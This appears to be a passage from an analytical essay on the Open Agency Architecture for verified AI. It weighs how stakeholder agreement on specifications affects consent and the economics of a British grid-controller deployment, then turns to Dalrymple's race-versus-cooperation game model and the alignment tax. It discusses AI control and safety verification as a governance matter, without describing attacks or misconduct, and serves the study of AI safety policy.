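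The British Grid Code gives an idea of how long a revision takes. In late 2019, the system operator proposed a specification for equipment that lets batteries and wind farms steady the grid as large spinning generators do. Ofgem approved it about two years later, in January 2022, even though compliance was voluntary. By contrast, an urgent change took about a week in spring 2020, when demand collapsed during the pandemic. It allowed the operator to order the disconnection of small generators as a last resort, and was set to expire that autumn. A regulator can therefore act quickly, but the owners of those generators had little time to object.

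Programmatic reviews also need renewal. The Bureau of Land Management began revising its solar plan in December 2022 and finished two years later, having added five states. The revision took less than half as long as the first plan, which suggests a second round can be faster, though this is only one case. US law now lets agencies rely on a programmatic review for five years unless important new circumstances arise. After five years, they must re-evaluate it. An OAA specification could be due for review after a similar period, or sooner if monitoring software detects that the world-model no longer fits.

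Reopening one clause may reopen others, because stakeholders often agree on clauses as a package, as in the Grand Canyon case. If a new law shortened the averaging period there, the power station's owners would want a looser emissions limit in return. If the existing agreement stays in force during the talks, the party that benefits from it also has little reason to hurry. An expiry date would put pressure on that party, but it could leave the grid without a valid specification if the talks fail.

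Revising a shared specification gets harder as more sites use it, because any operator might prefer the old version for local reasons. If ten of fifty operators keep the old version, two groups of stakeholders have to maintain two specifications, and each deployment pays a larger share of the cost.

An error in a shared specification also affects every site at once. During the 2019 power cut, many trains of the same family shut down when the frequency dropped, though they were supposed to keep running. Technicians had to go out to restart some of them. Fewer trains would have failed together if the operators had bought different ones. But more people check a shared specification than a local one, and one correction can fix it everywhere. Operators could reduce the risk by trying each revision at a few sites first.

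### Consent

Suppose stakeholders in Manchester agree on a grid specification, and a network company in Cornwall adopts it. People in Cornwall may accept the same limit on hospital outages, but nobody has asked them, and the OAA's appeal rests partly on the claim that the people affected have agreed.

One reply is that laws and technical standards also bind people who never agreed to them. Few people in Great Britain have read the Grid Code, and babies born this year will live under rules written before their birth. If this made reusing a specification illegitimate, most law would be illegitimate too. David Hume argued in 1748 against some philosophers' view that people consent to the law by staying in the country. He compared such a person to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea. Households are in a similar position, since they can change their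 electricity supplier but not the company that owns the wires.

Hume's argument suggests that individual consent is too strict a standard for any shared rule. Ammann asks only for a specification "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That weaker standard permits reuse, but somebody has to judge what people in Cornwall would endorse, and a company that wants to avoid the cost of asking them isn't neutral.

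The comparison with law also depends on safeguards that a specification may lack. People can vote out the politicians who pass a law, and courts can interpret the law in unusual cases. The Grid Code has some of these safeguards because Ofgem is a public body with duties set by Parliament. A privately negotiated specification has none of them until a public authority adopts it. In his comments to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple acknowledged that anyone who imposes an OAA must also say who gets bargaining power, and mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possibilities.

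The reply is therefore convincing if a regulator adopts the specification after public consultation, but weak if a company copies it from another region. Even if a regulator has approved the specification, people in a new region should be able to object when their circumstances differ, much as extraordinary circumstances can override a categorical exclusion. The islanders with one undersea cable, for example, would have good grounds to object.

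Asking people locally would increase c, possibly by a lot. At Climate Assembly UK's £4,800 per member, an assembly of 40 residents would cost £192,000, nearly all of the £0.2 million in the first example. But Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends, and residents who only had to review a few local limits could probably do it in one.

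## Does the overhead cancel the economic gain?

The controller's earnings have to pay for the stakeholder process, including any local consultation. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple looks for applications that could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and for a first demonstration in a field where full deployment would be worth billions in today's money. Ammann keeps the annual figure in her version.

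These targets are for whole fields once the technology is mature, so one controller in one region would produce only part of the benefit. They also don't separate what verified AI would add from what ordinary software would achieve anyway.

Dalrymple set two thresholds for AI as a whole. Verified systems should provide more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI until something better is available, and that period should last less than 15 years.

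### A £200 million example

Suppose a verified grid controller saves £200 million a year more than the next-best system, for ten years. Savings in later years are worth less today, so we discount them at 5.33 per cent a year, the rate in Dalrymple's thesis:

£200m × (1 − 1.0533⁻¹⁰) / 0.0533 ≈ £1,520m

A stakeholder process that costs £5 million would take 0.3 per cent of this. Starting the controller a year late would cost far more. If it still runs for ten years, every saving arrives a year later and the loss is £77 million. If the ten years end on a fixed date, perhaps because a better system will replace the controller, the first year's saving is gone and the loss is £190 million.

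| Delay | Loss if the ten years start later | Loss if the end date is fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | £39m | £95m |
| 1 year | £77m | £190m |
| 2 years | £150m | £370m |
| 8.4 years | £540m | £1,330m |

A first agreement on a grid is estimated to take six months to two years. The last row shows the average time for a dam licence with a settlement. This is an extreme comparison, because the owner would have needed much of that time for studies and permits anyway. Even that delay leaves 13 per cent of the gain in the worse case.

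With a fixed end date, each month of delay in the first year costs about £16 million, three times the price of the whole process. The operator should therefore spend freely on anything that saves time, such as more facilitators or a salary for someone at the tenants' association. Choosing a £2 million process that takes three months longer than a £5 million one would save £3 million but lose about £48 million to the delay.

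### What a grid controller could really save

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps electricity supply and demand equal across Great Britain by paying power stations, wind farms and batteries to produce more or less. According to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026), this balancing cost £3,093 million in the year to March 2026. A controller would have to cut that by 6.5 per cent to save £200 million.

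Saving £200 million a year would be hard because much of the cost of balancing the grid comes from a shortage of power lines. When the wind blows hard in Scotland, the lines can't carry all the electricity south, so NESO pays Scottish wind farms to produce less and other generators to replace them. These constraints accounted for £303 million of the £373 million total in March 2026, and a controller can't send power through lines that don't exist. The other costs, such as keeping plants in reserve, ran at an annual rate of about £730 million in February and March, so the controller would have to cut them by more than a quarter to save £200 million.

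Better decisions can also reduce the cost of constraints. NESO estimates that it saved £329 million in March by planning maintenance outages and network arrangements well, including nearly £30 million from a single arrangement between Elstree and Rye House, north of London. These estimates may overstate the savings, because they compare the actual cost with what NESO thinks it would otherwise have paid. They suggest that good planning is worth hundreds of millions of pounds, but also that people and ordinary software already achieve much of this saving. Only additional savings should count as a benefit of a verified controller.

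The control room sometimes "skips" a battery, which means it picks a more expensive plant for a job the battery could have done. Batteries' average skip rate fell from 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 38 per cent a year later, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). Some skips are unavoidable, for instance when the network around the battery is full. A better controller could reduce the rest, but the room for improvement is shrinking each year. NESO's *Annual NIA Summary 2024/25* describes an AI programme called Volta, which aims to transform the control room.

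The next-best system is therefore improving while the stakeholders negotiate. If the verified controller's advantage starts at £200 million a year and shrinks by 10 per cent annually, it is worth about £1,030 million over ten years instead of £1,520 million. Delay also becomes more damaging, because the early years are worth the most. Losing the first year would cost 18 per cent of the total, up from 12 per cent.

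Rising balancing costs could have the opposite effect. pv magazine, which covers the solar industry, reports a projection that balancing will cost around £8 billion a year by 2030 unless network upgrades speed up. A saving of £200 million would then be only 2.5 per cent of the total. But NESO expects building the upgrades sooner to save up to £4 billion, which would leave less for a controller to save.

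The operator might also struggle to tell whether it had saved £200 million a year. NESO publishes a benchmark that predicts balancing costs from the amount of wind power and the wholesale price of electricity. In 2025–26 the actual cost was £157 million above the benchmark, even though no new controller was in use. The saving would be about £17 million a month, and the benchmark was off by more than that in nine of the 12 months. Running both controllers on the same simulated days would be a fairer test, but the world-model would have to be accurate about costs as well as safety.

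### Smaller deployments

A single balancing service is a more modest target than the whole grid. NESO said that launching Quick Reserve, a service that corrects small imbalances before anything fails, could save consumers £29 million to £32 million a year. Modo Energy's *Batteries have saved GB consumers £188 million since December 2024* (2026) puts the savings from batteries in NESO's balancing market at £47 million over about a year and a half, or a little over £30 million a year. For a verified tool on a single service, £30 million a year is a generous figure, because the tool would have to save that much more than the existing software does.

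Some parts of balancing cost much less. In March 2026, NESO spent £0.4 million on inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to sudden changes in frequency. At that rate, a tool that cut this spending by 40 per cent would save about £2 million a year, and somewhat more if spending rises in summer, as it usually does.

The table compares these gains with three possible costs, from roughly the cost of a typical dam licence application to that of the most expensive ones.

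| Gain per year | Value over ten years | Share taken by a £1m process | By a £5m process | By a £40m process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £200m | £1,520m | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| £30m | £228m | 0.4% | 2.2% | 18% |
| £2m | £15m | 7% | 33% | 263% |

Delay reduces the value of a deployment by the same percentage in every row. A two-year delay reduces it by 10 per cent if the ten years of gains start later, and by 24 per cent if the end date is fixed. The cost of the process outweighs the loss from delay only for small deployments. If the process costs £5 million and delays deployment by one year, the two losses are equal at a gain of about £5 million a year.

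Small deployments are also vulnerable to upkeep costs. If stakeholder reviews of changes to the world-model cost £1 million a year, they would cost £7.6 million over ten years. With a £5 million first round, that would use up more than four-fifths of the inertia tool's £15 million, before counting the cost of any delay. Verifying such a tool would be affordable only if it shared a specification with others.

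### Who receives the gain

Only part of the saving would be available to pay for the process, although the calculation so far has counted all of it. Most of the benefit should go to consumers, because NESO recovers balancing costs through a charge on electricity, and the controller's developer would receive only the fee the operator agrees to. If that fee were 10 per cent of the savings, the developer would earn £152 million over ten years from the £200 million controller and £23 million from the £30 million tool. A £5 million process would take 3 per cent of the first fee and 22 per cent of the second, and the developer would still have to pay its engineers.

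Dalrymple's argument depends on developers choosing verified AI, so their share of the cost matters more than the total. The operator could pay for the stakeholder process, or a regulator could let it add the cost to customers' bills. Spread over millions of households, £5 million would be too small a charge to notice, but somebody would still have to agree to it before any savings appear.

Consumers may also save less than the headline figure. NESO's *Balancing costs* warns that cheaper balancing can require investment elsewhere in the system, so bills don't always fall by as much as balancing costs do. A household that accepts a slightly higher risk of losing power in return for lower bills would want to know this before the vote.

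### How much of the cost is extra

Only the extra cost of agreeing a specification should count against verified AI. NESO already holds a weekly open forum about recent control room decisions, runs workshops with industry on balancing costs and publishes stakeholder survey results twice a year. It would presumably consult people about an unverified AI controller too.

But the forum and the workshops serve the electricity industry, and they deal mainly with costs and past decisions. A hospital manager has little reason to attend, and nobody there is asked to choose an acceptable probability of a blackout. If the existing meetings could replace £1 million of a £5 million process, the remaining £4 million would still equal 26 per cent of the inertia tool's value. For the larger deployments, a £1 million saving is too small to matter.

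The same principle matters more for delay. If a conventional controller needs 18 months to pass the regulator's checks and a verified one needs 30, the stakeholder process and the proofs together add 12 months.

Overlapping the work can reduce the delay further. If the world-model takes 18 months and the stakeholder process 24, doing one after the other takes three and a half years. But people don't need a finished model to choose representatives, hold interviews, argue about weights and decide what is negotiable. If that work takes 15 of the 24 months, only the last nine, for testing the clauses and voting, have to wait for the model. The process then delays the controller by nine months instead of 24. With a fixed end date, this saves about £228 million on the £200 million controller, or 45 times the cost of the process.

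Some of the early work would be wasted. The hospital might spend months negotiating a limit on outages, only for the modellers to find that they can't predict when its generators will fail. On a large deployment, gaining 15 months would justify paying for quite a lot of wasted work.

Operators could also start with the decisions that cause the least conflict. They rarely disconnect customers, and most of a controller's savings would come from everyday choices about which plants to run. A verified controller could make those choices under a short list of safety rules, while human dispatchers continued to decide who loses power until the stakeholders had agreed on rules for that decision.

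People also disagree about everyday choices. ESS News mentions a 2024 open letter in which leading battery developers complained that the control room was ignoring them in favour of costlier gas plants. Both the developers and the gas plants' owners would want a say in how the controller chooses. But their dispute is about money, which is easier to divide than the risk of a blackout, and there are far fewer of them than households.

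### Rivals who skip the process

A competitor could sell the operator an unverified AI controller while the stakeholders are still negotiating. Great Britain has one national control room, so the first controller installed there might stay for years. The figures in the delay table would then be too optimistic, because they apply only if the verified controller is eventually installed. If two years of talks created a 20 per cent chance of losing the contract, the expected loss would be about £300 million, on top of the cost of the delay.

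Dalrymple's choice of applications partly answers this objection, because he wanted fields where a lack of reliability already keeps AI out. If an operator won't install an unverified controller at any price, a rival that skips verification can't deploy first. But the argument fails if the operator would install one after a few months of ordinary testing, and in that case there is also much less reason to verify the controller.

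New technology also spreads slowly for reasons unrelated to stakeholders. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that AI affects the economy only as people build applications and the rest of the economy adopts them, and that each stage has its own speed limit. Cautious engineers and old computer systems would slow a rival too.

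NESO's experience with batteries supports both sides. Two years after the developers' letter, the control room still skipped batteries more than a third of the time. Yet NESO launched new dispatch software in December 2023, and by March 2026 the operator was using more than 15 times as much battery power for balancing as in April 2023. A two-year negotiation starting at the launch would have missed most of that growth.

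A regulator could remove the rival's advantage by requiring every AI controller to go through the same process. The delay would still postpone the savings, but nobody could gain by skipping the process. Without such a rule, a slow process is most dangerous in fields where verified AI is only slightly better than the alternative.

### Avoided disputes

Supporters could reply that agreement prevents costly disputes later. On a large deployment, even a small effect would cover the cost of the process. A lawsuit that kept the £200 million controller switched off for its first 18 months would cost about £280 million. Lowering the chance of such a lawsuit by 5 percentage points would therefore be worth £14 million, nearly three times the price of the process. For the inertia tool, the same reduction would be worth only £140,000.

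The record of negotiated regulations gives no reason to assume that the overhead will fall, so a deployment should be able to pay for itself even if it doesn't.

### The programme as a whole

Dalrymple also needed verified AI to be attractive enough for companies and governments to adopt it together. In an appendix to the 2024 thesis, he models this as a game in which two players each choose verified or mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both, and winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if it turns out well. Verified AI makes an accident less likely, but a player who chooses it alone has very little chance of winning.

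He calls the share of mainstream AI's value that verified AI can still deliver α. For the first T years, players restrict themselves to verified systems and receive only a fraction α0 of the value. After that, the acute risk period is over and they receive all of it. If g is the value today of £1 in a year's time, or 1/1.0533, this gives:

α = g^T + α0(1 − g^T)

The first term is the value of unrestricted AI after T years, and the second is the value of restricted AI until then. For a successful programme, Dalrymple estimates T = 10 years and α0 = 16.9 per cent. The terms are then 59.5 and 6.8 per cent, which add up to his α of about 66 per cent.

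| | T | α0 | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalrymple's view of current opinion | 30 years | 3% | 23% |
| His hope for opinion after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 54% |
| His estimate of the reality by then | 10 years | 16.9% | 66% |
| The same, with less value in the meantime | 10 years | 12% | 64% |
| The same, with two more years | 12 years | 16.9% | 61% |
| Both | 12 years | 12% | 59% |

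A slow stakeholder process could affect either number. If it only delays individual deployments, it lowers α0. Losing two years out of ten reduced the grid controller's value by 24 per cent, and a similar loss everywhere would reduce α0 from 16.9 to about 13 per cent. The 12 per cent in the table is therefore slightly pessimistic, and even that lowers α by only 2 points.

If the whole programme has to wait for an agreement, for instance because the founding coalition can't settle the bargaining weights, T rises instead. One extra year loses about 2.5 points, as much as losing over a third of the economic value in the meantime. In this model, a slow global negotiation therefore does much more harm than many slow local ones.

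Whether a drop of a few points in the payoff from cooperating matters depends on how likely the players think an accident is. Suppose verified AI never causes an accident and mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing one, which Dalrymple treats as the least confident assumption. A player who expects the other to choose verified AI can do the same and get about 0.66, or choose mainstream AI, almost certainly win the race and expect 0.5. Cooperating is the better choice, and would still be better if its payoff fell to 0.61. But a player who puts the risk of an accident at 35 per cent expects 0.65 from choosing mainstream AI, so a fall from 0.66 to 0.64 would make cooperating the worse choice.

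The discount rate matters even more. Dalrymple took 5.33 per cent from American interest rates at the time, to reflect how impatient large investors are. At 10 per cent, α falls to 49 per cent even without stakeholder overhead, and cooperation fails even for a player who sees a 50 per cent chance of an accident. At 1 per cent, α is 92 per cent, and two more years lower it by only about 1.5 percentage points.

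The bargain between the players also has value in this model. Dalrymple assumes that the loser of a race between two verified projects keeps at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets, because the design would share control. If the loser kept only half, a player with an even chance of winning would expect about 0.5 from cooperation, no more than from defecting. A credible bargain is therefore worth about 16 points of α, several times the loss from a two-year delay. This applies to a bargain between the companies or governments in the race, since consulting households about one electricity grid would do little to reassure a rival government.

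Cooperation is fragile even when it is the better choice. Each player prefers verified AI only if it expects the other to choose it too, so both will race if they expect a race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would create a scientific consensus that would change what the players expected of each other.

Ammann's thesis no longer assumes that consensus will arrive in time. The thresholds of 5 per cent and 15 years were conditions for the cooperative outcome, so they have little bearing on the programme in its present form. Verified AI now has to win adopters one at a time, so the cost and delay of each deployment matter more than they did in the original plan. In the 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple cited the prospect of faster change as a reason to look for fields where the programme could have an impact sooner. A two-year negotiation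 over a specification would make that harder.

### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the extra cost of building an AI system safely instead of in the cheapest way. Kolly and Segerie listed a high alignment tax first among their criticisms of the OAA. Their complaint was about training, which they expected to be slow and expensive, though people sometimes take it to include the stakeholder process. They thought the leading laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, and longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing. They treated the political bargain as a separate problem, and their worry there was the difficulty of organising it, not the cost.

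The technical overhead could easily be much larger than the overhead of agreeing specifications with stakeholders. Dalrymple thought the full world-model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, though cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. A reviewer commenting on Kolly and Segerie's post thought even that comparison was far too optimistic. The reviewer also doubted that anyone could run a provably safe robot factory this way, which they considered about the least a useful AI should manage. If the reviewer is right, there would be little economic gain for the stakeholder process to cancel.

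These criticisms apply more to a model of the whole world than to a model of one grid, which engineers already simulate every day. Better AI has also reduced part of the overhead, since the programme no longer expects to pay for training specialised systems. As the AI's work gets cheaper, the hours people spend agreeing on specifications make up more of the remaining overhead.

In a later review of the post, one of its two authors called international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than expected. A pause of a year or more would give the parties time to negotiate, so the two delays could overlap. But a laboratory would be unlikely to agree to pause before it knew how much bargaining power it would have afterwards, so the hardest part of the negotiation would have to happen before the pause, while everyone was still racing.
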